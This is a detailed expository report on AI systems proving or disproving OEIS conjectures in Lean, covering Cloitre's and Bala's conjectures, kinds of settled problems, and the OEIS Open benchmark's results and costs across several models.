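Each fraction 1/(n − i) expands to 1/n + i/n² + i²/n³ + ⋯. Collecting the powers of n shows that the coefficient of 1/nᵗ in Cloitre's bracket is half the sum of iᵗ/2ⁱ over all integers i ≥ 0. The half appears because his formula has 2ⁿ⁺¹ in front instead of 2ⁿ.

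For t = 1 the sum is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + ... = 2, and half of it is 1. For t = 2 it is 1/2 + 4/4 + 9/8 + 16/16 + ... = 6, and half of it is 3. The next three sums are 26, 150 and 1,082, and their halves are 13, 75 and 541.

The expansion is inaccurate when i is close to n, but the factor 1/2ⁱ makes those terms tiny. The proof bounds these terms explicitly, a step the agent's approach doesn't need.

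A mathematician would probably prefer the second proof because it derives the formula, whereas the agent's proof only checks one that had already been guessed.

To bound the corrections, the later proof adds up the absolute values of a polynomial's coefficients instead of looking at its size on a circle. This total is 2 for a complete cycle, 1 − (−z)ᴸ. The total for a product of polynomials is at most the product of their totals, so the same saving follows by elementary algebra.

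Neither proof uses an exact formula that has been on the OEIS entry since at least 2019, when Alois P. Heinz contributed a program based on it. In this formula, a(n) is the sum of the following expression over i from 1 to n:

(1/i) · (sum of φ(d) · 2^(i/d) over the odd divisors d of i) − 1

Here φ(d) is the number of whole numbers from 1 to d that have no common factor with d except 1. The terms for d = 1 are 2ⁱ/i, and they add up to exactly S(n). Every other odd divisor is at least 3, so the remaining terms add up to less than 5 · 2^(n/3). For n = 30 this bound is 5,120, compared with nearly two million for the agent's bound.

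The formula would not have saved the agent all the work, because it would first have had to prove the formula in Lean. The usual proof also relies on roots of unity. It also uses a fact noted on the OEIS entry for A082550, that there are as many sets with an integer average and largest element n as there are nonempty subsets of {1, ..., n} whose sum is divisible by n. Still, a person who trusted the entry could have proved Cloitre's conjecture in half a page.

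### Determinants of Apéry numbers

The second conjecture is about the Apéry numbers, which begin 1, 5, 73, 1445, 33001. Roger Apéry introduced them in the 1970s to prove that 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + 1/4³ + ... is irrational. The m-th Apéry number, counting from zero, is the sum of the squares of the products binomial(m, k) · binomial(m + k, k) for k from 0 to m. For m = 2 the products are 1, 6 and 6, and 1 + 36 + 36 = 73.

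A228143 arranges these numbers in square grids and takes their determinants. The entry in row i and column j is Apéry number i + j, again counting from zero. The first three grids are:

```text
1        1   5        1     5     73
         5  73        5    73   1445
                     73  1445  33001
```

The determinant of the second grid is 1 · 73 − 5 · 5 = 48, and that of the third is 161,856. The sequence therefore begins 1, 48, 161856.

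Peter Bala made his conjecture about this sequence on 22 April 2018, according to the entry, OEIS's *Determinant of the (n+1) X (n+1) Hankel-type matrix*. He used the determinants as the coefficients of an infinite series:

A(x) = 1 + 48x + 161856x² + ...

Replacing x by x/3 divides the n-th coefficient by 3ⁿ, which gives A(x/3) = 1 + 16x + 17984x² + .... Bala conjectured that A(x/3) is the eighth power of a series with integer coefficients, and he checked the coefficients up to x³⁰. Most series do not have this property. For example, the eighth root of 1 + x begins 1 + x/8 − 7x²/128.

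### Remainders on division by 4 and by 3

The agent's proof starts with the remainders of the Apéry numbers. On division by 4, every one of them leaves remainder 1. To see why, rewrite the product that defines them:

binomial(m, k) · binomial(m + k, k) = binomial(m + k, 2k) · binomial(2k, k)

For k ≥ 1, the last factor is even because it is twice binomial(2k − 1, k − 1). The square of the product is then a multiple of 4, so only the k = 0 term, which is 1, affects the remainder.

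The remainders on division by 3 alternate between 1 and 2. Since 2 and −1 differ by 3, this means that the m-th Apéry number has the same remainder as (−1)ᵐ. The proof replaces the squared products in the sum with the products themselves, taken with alternating signs. For m = 3, the products are 1, 12, 30 and 20. Their squares add up to 1,445, which has the same remainder on division by 3 as their alternating sum, 1 − 12 + 30 − 20 = −1. By a standard identity, the alternating sum is always (−1)ᵐ, so it is enough to show that each squared product has the same remainder as the product with its sign.

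Two nineteenth-century theorems about binomial coefficients do this. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times 3 divides binomial(2k, k) equals the number of carries when one adds k to itself in base 3. If k has a digit 2, there is a carry, so the product and its square are both divisible by 3 and have remainder 0.

If k has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, we can find binomial(2k, k) modulo 3 with Lucas's theorem, by working digit by digit and multiplying the results. Each digit 0 of k contributes 1, and each digit 1 contributes binomial(2, 1) = 2, which is −1 modulo 3. The number of 1s is odd exactly when k is odd, so the product is (−1)ᵏ modulo 3. For example, 3 is written 10 in base 3, and binomial(6, 3) = 20 is −1 modulo 3.

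In the other factor, binomial(m + k, 2k), the digits of 2k are all 0 or 2, and each contributes 0 or 1, so the factor's remainder is 0 or 1. The whole product then has remainder 0 or (−1)ᵏ, so multiplying it by the sign (−1)ᵏ has the same effect as squaring it.

Mathlib contains both theorems, so the agent didn't have to prove them. The observation about the squares is probably the least routine part of this proof, but the result was not new. *Hankel-type determinants for some combinatorial sequences* (Zhu and Sun, 2016) attributes the pattern for 3 to a 1982 paper by Ira Gessel. Gessel also proved that the remainders on division by 8 alternate between 1 and 5, which implies the pattern for 4.

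### From remainders to determinants

Adding a multiple of one row to another does not change a determinant. If every entry in a row is a multiple of some number, so is the determinant. The agent's proof uses these two facts to deduce the divisibility of the determinants from the remainders.

For division by 4, subtract the top row from each of the others. In the 3 × 3 grid this gives:

```text
 1     5     73
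 4    68   1372
72  1440  32928
```

All Apéry numbers leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the difference between any two is a multiple of 4. Each of the two lower rows contributes a factor of 4, so the determinant is a multiple of 16. In general, the n-th determinant is a multiple of 4ⁿ.

The remainders on division by 3 alternate, so one adds the top row to every second row and subtracts it from the others. The middle row becomes 6, 78, 1518, and the bottom row is again 72, 1440, 32928, all multiples of 3. The n-th determinant is therefore also a multiple of 3ⁿ, which is why Bala could divide by 3ⁿ and still have integers.

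The eighth root requires every coefficient after the first to be a multiple of 16. For n ≥ 2, the factor 4ⁿ is already a multiple of 16. For n = 1, the row argument gives only a factor of 4, but computing the determinant by hand gives 48 = 3 · 16. Every determinant after the first is therefore a multiple of 16 · 3ⁿ.

### Taking the eighth root

It follows that A(x/3) = 1 + 16Y, where Y is a series with integer coefficients:

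Y = x + 1124x² + 90283904x³ + ...

The agent looked for a root of the form 1 + 2X. Its eighth power is 1 + 16X + 112X² + 448X³ + ..., where every coefficient after the first is a multiple of 16. The equation (1 + 2X)⁸ = 1 + 16Y then simplifies to

X + 7X² + 28X³ + ... = Y

One can solve this for the coefficients of X in order:

- The coefficient of x has to be 1.
- The coefficient of x² has to be 1124 − 7 = 1117, because 7X² already contributes 7.
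- The coefficient of x³ has to be 90283904 − 14 · 1117 − 28 = 90268238.

At each step the new coefficient appears without a multiplier, so finding it never requires division, and all the coefficients are integers. Doubling them gives the root 1 + 2x + 2234x² + 180536476x³ + ..., which matches the terms Bala listed on the OEIS entry.

Adamczewski's test also produced a second proof of this conjecture, for $23. It uses the same remainders but combines columns instead of rows, and it expands the eighth root with the binomial series:

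(1 + 16Y)^(1/8) = 1 + 2Y − 14Y² + 140Y³ − ...

The proof then shows, one prime at a time, that no denominators remain. Substituting Y gives 2 · 1124 − 14 = 2234 for the coefficient of x², as before. The agent's construction is more elementary because it avoids fractions.

A factor of 8 in the coefficients would not have been enough in general, because the eighth root of 1 + 8x begins 1 + x − 7x²/2. Pomerat and Straub (2024) show in *Criteria for the integrality of nth roots of power series* that the eighth root of 1 + ax has integer coefficients exactly when a is a multiple of 16.

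### How much was already in the literature

The step from a factor of 16 to an integer eighth root is a special case of a theorem by Heninger, Rains and Sloane (2005). In *On the Integrality of nth Roots of Generating Functions*, they proved that a series has an n-th root with integer coefficients if it begins with 1 and all its other coefficients are multiples of μ, where μ is n multiplied by each distinct prime that divides n. For n = 8, the only such prime is 2, so μ = 16.

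The divisibility of the determinants was also known. Zhu and Sun proved in 2016 that the n-th determinant is a multiple of 24ⁿ, as Sun had conjectured. The agent proved the weaker result that it is a multiple of 12ⁿ. Zhu and Sun's proof replaces the Apéry numbers with certain weighted sums of them (1, 6, 84, 1680 and so on), which leaves the determinants unchanged. All the sums from 1680 onward are multiples of 24, and a short argument deals with the first three.

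Together, the two papers prove Bala's conjecture in a few lines. Dividing the n-th determinant by 3ⁿ leaves a multiple of 8ⁿ, which is a multiple of 16 for n ≥ 2. For n = 1, the quotient is 16. The theorem of Heninger and colleagues then gives the eighth root. Both papers were available when Bala posted the conjecture in 2018, so an expert who knew them could have proved it the same day.

This is consistent with the finding by Tsoukalas and colleagues that the conjecture was previously unproved, since neither paper states it, but it makes the proof a smaller achievement than eight years as an open conjecture might suggest. The OEIS entry may have hidden the connection, because it lists the divisibility by 24ⁿ as a conjecture, together with the claim that the determinants are positive, which Zhu and Sun could not prove. A reader who relied on the entry would not have known that the harder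 half of Bala's conjecture had already been proved.

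## Which kinds of conjecture fell and which held out

Tsoukalas and colleagues identify only two of the 44 conjectures by A-number. The one about A051293 describes how fast a sequence grows, and the one about A228143 concerns divisibility. Their preprint doesn't list the other 42 or sort them by kind. A reader who wants a breakdown has to open the released Lean files one at a time, and six or seven of the 44 have no released file.

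Adamczewski's later test gives a fuller picture, though of a different group of conjectures. Across all his experiments, models settled 160 of the 492, with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 accounting for 153. He describes the 100 that cost the most, including A051293 and A228143, which AlphaProof Nexus also proved. He wrote on the SeqFan list that DeepMind's team had settled "a number of these" first, but he gave no figure. The two projects together settled 202 conjectures if they share only those two, or 160 if his models also settled the other 42 that AlphaProof Nexus proved. That leaves between 290 and 332 that neither project settled.

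### Sorting 100 settled conjectures

Adamczewski does not group the 100 by kind. The table below does so according to what each conjecture states.

| Kind of conjecture | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|
| Supercongruences | 9 | 1 |
| Other divisibility and integrality | 16 | 2 |
| Identities, formulas and counts | 14 | 2 |
| Existence claims and lists of exceptions | 4 | 11 |
| Limits and growth | 10 | 2 |
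| Primes and prime tests | 7 | 4 |
| Inequalities and restricted values | 7 | 1 |
| Particular numbers | 4 | 1 |
| Links to other conjectures | 3 | 0 |
| Determinants | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 76 | 24 |

The grouping is a judgment, and several conjectures would fit two rows. It relies on short descriptions by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also wrote the proof summaries. Lean checked the proofs but not these descriptions. The table omits the 53 cheapest results, so it probably underrepresents the easier kinds of conjecture.

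Proofs outnumbered disproofs by about three to one, but most of the existence claims were false. Supercongruences were the most expensive kind. They made up four of the five costliest results, at $103 to $130 each.

Tsoukalas and colleagues say that their agents do best where Mathlib is mature and a task splits into manageable subgoals. The rows with many proofs mostly fit that description.

### Supercongruences

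For many sequences, the terms with index p and index 1 differ by a multiple of p for every prime p. A supercongruence is a similar statement in which the difference is divisible by a higher power of p, such as p³, than general theory predicts. Peter Bala proposed all ten supercongruences in the table.

One of them is the conjecture about the three-block words that A141057 counts. If a block has i copies of one letter, j of another and k of the third, it has n!/(i! j! k!) possible arrangements. All three blocks contain the same letters, so the sequence adds up the cubes of these numbers. For n = 5 the sum is:

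| i, j, k in some order | Orders | Arrangements of a block | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 6 | 5 | 750 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 6 | 10 | 6,000 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 20 | 24,000 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 30 | 81,000 |
| Total | | | 111,753 |

The proof separates the terms in which p divides all of i, j and k from the rest. Here p is 5, and only the top row meets this condition. It contributes 3, which is the count for n = 1. In every other row the number of arrangements is a multiple of 5, so its cube is a multiple of 125. The counts for n = 5 and n = 1 therefore differ by a multiple of 125.

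For larger n, the proof also needs a congruence between matching terms. For n = 10, the term with 5, 5, 0 has to match the term with 1, 1, 0 for n = 2. The numbers of arrangements are 252 and 2, which differ by 250, again a multiple of 125. This congruence is standard for primes from 5 upward but fails for 3, where the corresponding numbers are 20 and 2. The model proved a stronger version in Lean and used it for all the matching terms.

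The extra powers of p come from cancellation between reciprocals. For p = 5, pairing 1 with 1/4 and 1/2 with 1/3 gives the sums 5/4 and 5/6, which add up to 25/12. The numerator is a multiple of 5², not just of 5. Most of the supercongruence proofs in the table use some form of this pairing, so experience with one helps with the next.

Some of Bala's formulas also contain coefficients that make two errors cancel. A357569, for example, is binomial(3n, n)² − 27·binomial(2n, n). When n goes from 1 to 5, binomial(3n, n)² increases by 9,018,000 and 27·binomial(2n, n) increases by 6,750. Both increases are divisible by 5³ but not by 5⁴, but the coefficient 27 makes their difference, 9,011,250, divisible by 5⁴. The model's proof for higher powers of primes uses the same cancellation. The proof cost $30.

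The one false supercongruence failed by a single factor of 7. Bala conjectured that in A361713 the terms with index pʳ and pʳ⁻¹ differ by a multiple of p⁴ʳ⁺¹ for every prime p ≥ 7 and every r ≥ 2. For p = 7 and r = 6, the difference should be a multiple of 7²⁵, but it is a multiple only of 7²⁴. The larger of the two terms is a sum of 117,649 products of binomial coefficients. The disproof computes only that term's remainder on division by 7²⁵, and it tracks factors of 7 separately because one cannot divide by 7 when working modulo 7²⁵.

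### Factorials and floors

Many of the other divisibility conjectures concern factorials. Legendre's formula gives the number of times a prime p divides n! as ⌊n/p⌋ + ⌊n/p²⌋ + ⌊n/p³⌋ + ..., where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. For example, 3 divides 10! four times, because ⌊10/3⌋ = 3 and ⌊10/9⌋ = 1.

In 2025 Bala conjectured that 30n − 1 always divides the nth term of A211417:

(30n)! n! / ((15n)! (10n)! (6n)!)

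For n = 1 this is 77,636,318,760, which is 29 × 2,677,114,440. By Legendre's formula, each power q of a prime contributes

⌊30n/q⌋ + ⌊n/q⌋ − ⌊15n/q⌋ − ⌊10n/q⌋ − ⌊6n/q⌋

to that prime's exponent. The contribution depends only on the remainder of n on division by q, and it is never negative.

If q divides 30n − 1, we can replace n by its remainder modulo q, and 30n/q is then slightly more than a whole number j below 30. Since j shares no factor with 30, it is 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29. The contribution is j − ⌊j/2⌋ − ⌊j/3⌋ − ⌊j/5⌋, which equals 1 in all eight cases. For example, j = 7 gives 7 − 3 − 2 − 1 = 1. Every prime therefore divides the term at least as many times as it divides 30n − 1, which proves the conjecture. The whole run cost $5.

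Conjectures like this suit Lean because a statement about infinitely many enormous numbers comes down to a few inequalities between small ones.

### Determinants

For A228304, whose nth term is the sum of (−1)ᵏ · binomial(n, k)⁴ over all k, Sun made a conjecture about the determinants of p-by-p grids, one for each odd prime p. The entry in row i and column j, counting from zero, is term i + j of the sequence. Here is the grid for p = 3, with the remainders on division by 3 beside it.

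```text
   1    0  -14        1  0  1
   0  -14    0        0  1  0
 -14    0  786        1  0  0
```

In the second grid, every entry below the diagonal from bottom left to top right is zero, so the determinant is the product of the entries on that diagonal, up to a sign. Here it is −1, as Sun predicted. The proof uses Lucas's theorem to show that this pattern of zeros appears for every odd prime, which avoids expanding a large determinant. It also covers a companion sequence in Sun's conjecture.

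The other determinant conjecture, about A226163, took more work and cost $42. The entries of its grids are Legendre symbols, which record whether a number has the same remainder as a square when divided by an odd prime p. The proof shows that the determinant is zero if p leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and nonzero if p leaves remainder 1. For the nonzero case, the proof replaces each symbol with a power modulo p and splits the grid into factors whose determinants are easier to find.

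### Identities and counts

Bala's conjecture about A002897 is an identity. It states that binomial(2n, n)³ is the coefficient of xⁿyⁿzⁿ in

(1 + x + y + z)²ⁿ · (1 + x + y − z)ⁿ · (1 + x − y + z)ⁿ

For n = 1, the last two factors multiply to (1 + x)² − (y − z)². Multiplying its terms 2x and 2yz by 2yz and 2x, respectively, from the square of the first factor gives a coefficient of xyz equal to 4 + 4 = 8, or 2³. The general proof uses the same simplification, then a standard identity for sums of squared binomial coefficients. Most of the difficulty is in specifying in Lean how to extract a coefficient from a polynomial in three variables.

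In 2021, Gus Wiseman conjectured that A052709, which the OEIS defines algebraically, also counts certain sequences of positive integers. These sequences use every integer from 1 to their maximum and contain no three terms, adjacent or not, that never decrease from left to right. For example, 13 sequences of length 3 use every integer from 1 to their maximum. Excluding 111, 112, 122 and 123, which never decrease, leaves nine, which matches the term of A052709 with index 4.

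The proof removes every copy of the largest number from such a sequence, leaving a shorter sequence of the same type. This gives a rule for computing each count from earlier ones. Several proofs in this group show that two sequences have the same first terms and follow the same rule, so by induction they are identical. Lean handles this pattern well because each step needs only a small algebraic check.

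### Limits and inequalities

In 2010 Paul D. Hanna made a conjecture about A181546 and related sequences, whose terms are sums of the L-th powers of binomial(n − k, k) over all k. For L = 1 the sums are the Fibonacci numbers, and the ratio of consecutive terms approaches the golden ratio φ, about 1.618. Hanna's formula amounts to saying that the ratio approaches φᴸ for every L. For A181546, L is 4, so the limit would be about 6.854.

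The proof shows that for large n almost all of the sum comes from terms with k close to 0.276n. Increasing n by 1 multiplies binomial(n − k, k) by (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1 − 2k). At this k the factor is close to 0.724/0.447, or 1.618, and taking the L-th power gives Hanna's limit. The rest of the proof bounds the terms with k far from 0.276n. The A051293 proofs also isolate a main part and bound the rest.

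Inequalities can need much deeper mathematics. The nth term of A048153 is the sum of the remainders when 1², 2², ..., n² are divided by n. In 2025 Aspen A. M. Meissner conjectured that this sum is at most (n² − 1)/2, rounded down. For n = 7 the remainders are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 14, and the bound is 24.

The proof compares this sum with a mirror sum that uses −1², −2² and so on. For n = 7 the mirror sum is 6 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 3 + 6 = 28. The two sums add up to at most n(n − 1), which is 42 for n = 7, so the proof only has to show that the original sum is never larger than the mirror sum. That step uses Gauss sums and Dirichlet L-series, tools for studying how squares and primes are distributed among the possible remainders. The run cost $86, more than any other in the table except those for the four most expensive supercongruences.

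### Claims that fell to one number

Sun proposed six of the 11 false claims in the row on existence and exceptions. One is his 2018 conjecture for A303639, about sums of two squares and two numbers from the list 1, 3, 10, 35, and so on. It fails at 800,322,180.

Only 16 numbers on the list are small enough to use, so there are 136 pairs to subtract. By a classical theorem, a positive whole number is not a sum of two squares if some prime that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 appears an odd number of times in its factorization. Subtracting 1 and 35, for instance, leaves 800,322,144, which is 3 × 266,774,048 and contains the prime 3 exactly once. Every other pair fails for a similar reason, so the complete disproof, which cost $7, is a list of 136 such facts.

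Counterexamples can be much smaller and still go unnoticed if the conjecture has several parameters. For A263326, Sun considered the sum of 1/(d + k)ˢ over the divisors d of n and conjectured that for fixed k and s, no two values of n give sums with the same fractional part. But with k = 31 and s = 1, n = 5 and n = 1,829 both give 17/288, because 1/62 + 1/90 + 1/1860 = 1/36.

Adamczewski's models could search for large counterexamples with Python and SageMath, a computer algebra system, while DeepMind's agent could only edit Lean files and call AlphaProof. Such counterexamples are therefore probably rarer among the 44 than among the 160.

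Some disproofs do not give a specific counterexample. In the sequence A120424, each term is the sum of the two before it, with even terms halved before adding. Reed Kelly conjectured in 2006 that half of all terms are even and that infinitely many pairs of neighboring terms differ by 1. A model proved that the two claims cannot both be true. The Lean statement combined them, so this counts as a disproof, but it does not show which claim is false.

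### Certifying a counterexample in Lean

Finding a counterexample is often easier than getting Lean to accept it. Sun's conjecture about A232616 shows why. The nth term of this sequence is the smallest m for which the numbers 2ᵏ − k, with k running from 1 to m, leave every possible remainder when divided by n. For n = 3 the remainders are 1, 2, 2 and 0, so the third term is 4. Sun conjectured that the nth term is always below 2(pₙ − 1), where pₙ is the nth prime. For n = 3 this limit is 8.

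The counterexample is n = 550,172, for which the limit is at most 17,135,926. The remainder 63,945 first appears at k = 17,135,927. An ordinary program can confirm this quickly, but Lean's kernel has to check it without compiled code.

The disproof groups values of k to avoid checking 17 million powers one at a time. When n = 550,172, the remainders of 2ᵏ on division by n repeat every 29,400 steps from k = 2 onward. Values of k that differ by a multiple of 29,400 therefore give the same remainder for 2ᵏ, and only the subtracted k changes. Within each such group, finding where 2ᵏ − k leaves remainder 63,945 means solving a linear equation. Only 150 of the 29,400 groups contain solutions, and in each of them the solutions are 82,525,800 apart.

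The model also had to bound the 550,172nd prime. It used a sieve, which finds primes by crossing out multiples, and proved that the sieve works. The sieve stores its yes-or-no answers as binary digits of large whole numbers. Lean's kernel can do arithmetic on such numbers quickly, so it can process many answers in one operation.

The disproof also had to show that all 550,172 remainders eventually appear, which a person reading the OEIS entry would hardly think to question. The formal definition takes the smallest number of steps needed for every remainder to appear, and Lean defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. If some remainder never appeared, the term would therefore be 0 and Sun's bound would hold. The run cost $56.

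Other disproofs needed different tricks. For A261876, a model had to count the ways to write 69,383 as a sum of four squares with certain properties. It stored thousands of counts as the digits of one number in base 2³³, so that a single multiplication could combine them. For A354747, the disproof showed that 2 · 100,943 · 3ᵐ − 1 is prime for m = 39,101, although Felix Fröhlich had conjectured that it is never prime for m ≥ 1. This prime has 18,662 digits, too many for trial division, but adding 1 to it gives a product whose prime factors are obvious, and a classical primality test can use those factors.

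These proofs suit an automated prover because, once it has the right number, each remaining task is finite. The amount of computation needed depends on how cleverly the prover can shorten the calculation.

### Rare primes as counterexamples

Several proposed tests for primes failed because of primes with unusual properties. Term k of A064169 is the numerator minus the denominator of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k. In 2019 Amiram Eldar and Thomas Ordowski conjectured that a number n above 2 divides term n − 2 exactly when n is prime. For n = 5, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, so the term is 11 − 6 = 5, which is divisible by 5.

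The conjecture fails at 283,686,649, the square of 16,843. For every prime p ≥ 5, the numerator of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(p − 1) is a multiple of p². When p is 16,843, the numerator is also a multiple of p³, which makes 16,843 a Wolstenholme prime. The extra factor of p is enough for p² to pass the test. A related conjecture about A309391 also fails at 283,686,649.

Petros Hadjicostas conjectured that the nth term of A335023 is 1 exactly when n + 1 is prime. This fails in a similar way, because the term is also 1 when n + 1 is the square of 1,093. Every odd prime p divides 2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1, but 1,093 is a Wieferich prime, which means that p² divides it too. Someone who knows the short lists of such primes can test their squares directly instead of working upward from 1. Language models are trained on text about these primes, which may give them an advantage over a simple search.

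### Three results that settle nothing

Three of the 16 results in the row for identities, formulas and counts leave the original conjecture open, so at most 13 settle it. The supposed disproof of Antti Karttunen's conjecture about A379240 relies on a mix-up of two sequences, and the Lean version of Neil Sloane's conjecture about A145062 was empty.

The other failure concerns A383466. Scott Shannon and Sloane conjectured that n regular pentagrams of any size and position divide the plane into at most 10n² − 5n + 2 regions, the maximum for equal pentagrams with a common center. The Lean version represented an arrangement by a single number, without modeling any pentagrams. It defined the region count as the smaller of that number and 10n² − 5n + 2, so the conjectured maximum was correct by definition. Test lemmas could not have exposed the error, because the definition gives the right terms.

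The runs for A379240 and A383466 cost $6 and $10, so neither falls under Adamczewski's rule of distrusting results that cost less than $5. Another run also resolved Karttunen's conjecture for less than $1, so the cost of the same wrong result can vary considerably.

### What held out

Adamczewski's paper describes only settled conjectures, but its data on proposers can be used to estimate how many of the unsettled ones are Sun's. Sun proposed about 180 of the 492 conjectures and at most 13 of the 100 settled ones in the table, where two entries name no proposer. Even if he proposed all 60 of the other settled conjectures, about 107 of his were still unsettled after Adamczewski's runs, which is about a third of the 332 that remained. If his share of those 60 is as low as in the table, he proposed about half of the unsettled conjectures.

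Of the 11 settled conjectures that carry Sun's name, seven were false and four were proved. Two of the proofs concern integrality and determinants, and the other two establish links to famous conjectures. Sun often conjectures that every number has some representation involving primes, but no proof in the table shows a claim of this kind.

These claims are hard to prove even when they are probably true. No finite computation can confirm one, although a single counterexample would refute it. Methods that work for factorials and binomial coefficients do not help much, because they deal with products and these claims are about sums. The number of representations usually grows with n, so exceptions become less and less likely, but a proof has to rule them out altogether. For Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, classical methods show that exceptions are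 rare but not that there are none.

Some conjectures about primes are easier. The nth term of A194806 is the size of the smallest set of numbers up to n whose pairwise products include every number from 1 to n. Robert Israel conjectured that this term is at most a constant multiple of the number of primes up to n. A model proved this for $7. The proof uses a rough estimate of how many primes there are up to n, which follows from the size of binomial coefficients, and doesn't depend on where any particular prime lies.

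Proving that one conjecture implies another can also be much easier than proving either. For example, Sun conjectured in 2014 (A236566) that odd numbers above 61 can be written as 2p + q, where p and q are prime and the (p + 2)th prime is the smaller member of a twin pair. The prime p = 3 meets this last condition because the fifth prime is 11 and 13 is also prime.

Sun's conjecture implies that there are infinitely many twin prime pairs. If there were only finitely many, then only finitely many primes p would qualify. The product of these primes times 21 is an odd number N, so the conjecture gives N = 2p + q for one of these p and some prime q. Since p divides both N and 2p, it also divides q. But q is at least 19p, so it cannot be prime. A model proved this implication and a second one for $3.

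That proof counted because the implication was itself one of the 492 conjectures. If the target had been Sun's claim about odd numbers, the same argument would not have counted, because it neither proves nor disproves that claim. To count such results, someone would have to decide which famous problems qualify and state them in Lean too. Adamczewski's count therefore does not distinguish between a conjecture that a model has shown to be as hard as a famous problem and one on which it has made no progress.

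## Running the same 492 conjectures with other models

Companies that announce their AI has solved open problems seldom disclose how many problems the system tried, what the failures cost, or how much mathematicians helped. Adamczewski designed OEIS Open to supply this information. Every model gets the same Lean statements and budget, and works without human help. Epoch AI has released the code, so anyone can run the test on another model.

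Testing AI on open problems is difficult because there is no answer key. Two earlier benchmarks, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, use problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with a rare property. This excludes most research mathematics, which calls for proofs of general statements. The object may also not exist. By its creators' estimate, 10% to 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems are unsolvable. In OEIS Open, a model can resolve a false conjecture by proving its negation, unless the conjecture can be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms.

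### One attempt each, for up to $50

The agent in OEIS Open is a plain loop in which the model calls a tool, reads the output, and decides what to do next. It has a command shell, a text editor, and a tool that reports its remaining time and budget. Through the shell it can run Lean, Python and SageMath, but it has no internet access. An attempt ends when the model settles the conjecture, spends $50, or has worked for 72 hours, and it usually reaches the spending limit first.

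Adamczewski ran three models once on each of the 492 conjectures. The table includes DeepMind's result for comparison.

| System | Settled | Share of 492 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 128 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 108 | 22% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 44 | 9% |

A second proof checker lowers Claude Opus 4.8's total to 144, which hardly changes its score.

The three models mostly settled the same conjectures. Across all his experiments, including some with larger budgets, Adamczewski counts 160 settled conjectures, only 13 more than Claude Opus 4.8 settled in a single run. GPT-5.5's 128 must therefore include well over 100 that Claude Opus 4.8 also settled. If the two models' successes were independent, they would share only about 38. Whether a conjecture is settled seems to depend much more on the conjecture than on luck or on which of these models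 tries it.

### A larger budget on a random 100

Adamczewski also took a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, which he calls OEIS Open Lite, and raised the cap to $200. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 43, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 29. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 settled between 36 and 41, depending on the version of the agent. He concludes that the two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are not qualitatively better than the previous generation.

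His list of settled conjectures supports this. Six of Claude Fable 5's 44 successes, including the four most expensive supercongruences and the counterexample to Sun's bound on A232616, cost between $56 and $130. Under a $50 cap, it would have settled at most 38. Claude Opus 4.8 had already settled at least 35 of the same 100 conjectures for no more than $50 each, so the newer model's advantage at equal cost was small.

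Because the 100 conjectures are a random sample, Adamczewski could scale the best score, 44%, up to the full set of 492, which gives about 216 conjectures. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is wide, from roughly 170 to 260.

The true number is probably in the lower half of that range, because the sample seems to have been slightly easier than the full set. Scaling up Claude Opus 4.8's 35 successes in the same way gives at least 172 for the full set, but the model settled 147. Reducing 216 in the same proportion gives about 185.

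### How the solve rate rises with spending

A single run also provides an estimate of what each model would have settled with a smaller budget. If a model settled a conjecture after spending $12, it would presumably have settled it under any cap above $12. Adamczewski plots the share of conjectures each model had settled against the amount spent per conjecture. The estimate is imperfect because the agents know their budget and might have worked differently with a smaller one.

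On these curves, the solve rate rises by roughly ten percentage points each time the spending limit grows tenfold. This is a log-linear relationship, in which multiplying the budget by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the score. Going from $50 to $200 multiplies the budget by four, which should add about six points:

10 · log₁₀(4) ≈ 6

Six percentage points on the full set of 492 is about 30 conjectures. If Claude Opus 4.8 went from settling 147 conjectures to settling 177, the 315 runs that still failed would each cost another $150, or about $47,000 in total. Each additional conjecture would then cost about $1,600, compared with $10 for a typical settled one.

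Adamczewski saw no clear plateau at $200 and expects larger budgets to settle more conjectures, at exponentially growing cost. If scores kept rising at the same rate, reaching 54% would cost $2,000 per conjecture and reaching 64% would cost $20,000. Extrapolating much further is unreliable. The trend would put a perfect score at about $80 million per conjecture, but nothing in the data suggests that a larger budget alone would enable a current model to prove Sun's conjectures about sums of primes.

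### More papers and a more elaborate agent

Adamczewski tried two changes to the agent on the random 100 conjectures. The first was to add an offline library of 476,000 pure mathematics papers from the preprint server arXiv, dated up to 2022. The second was to use a version called DeepAgent, which can delegate work to subagents, keep notes in a persistent memory, and maintain a to-do list. DeepAgent also has a longer prompt with more advice about how to work.

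Neither addition made a measurable difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 28 or 29 conjectures with every version, and the small differences for the other two models tested with the additions could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran only with the plain agent, so it is unknown whether stronger models would have benefited more from the additions.

It is a little surprising that the library didn't help, since two published papers together prove the conjecture about A228143. But a model has to guess that a useful theorem exists, search for it, and then prove it in Lean if Mathlib lacks it. The library may also have contained little that would help with most of these conjectures, since many need only standard techniques and the models had already learned a great deal of mathematics in training.

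### Why the simple agent settled more

Claude Opus 4.8 settled more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus, with a much simpler agent. Adamczewski relates this to the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods which exploit computing power eventually beat methods with human ideas built in. On this view, giving a model simple tools and letting it decide how to use them is better than prescribing an evolutionary search with ratings.

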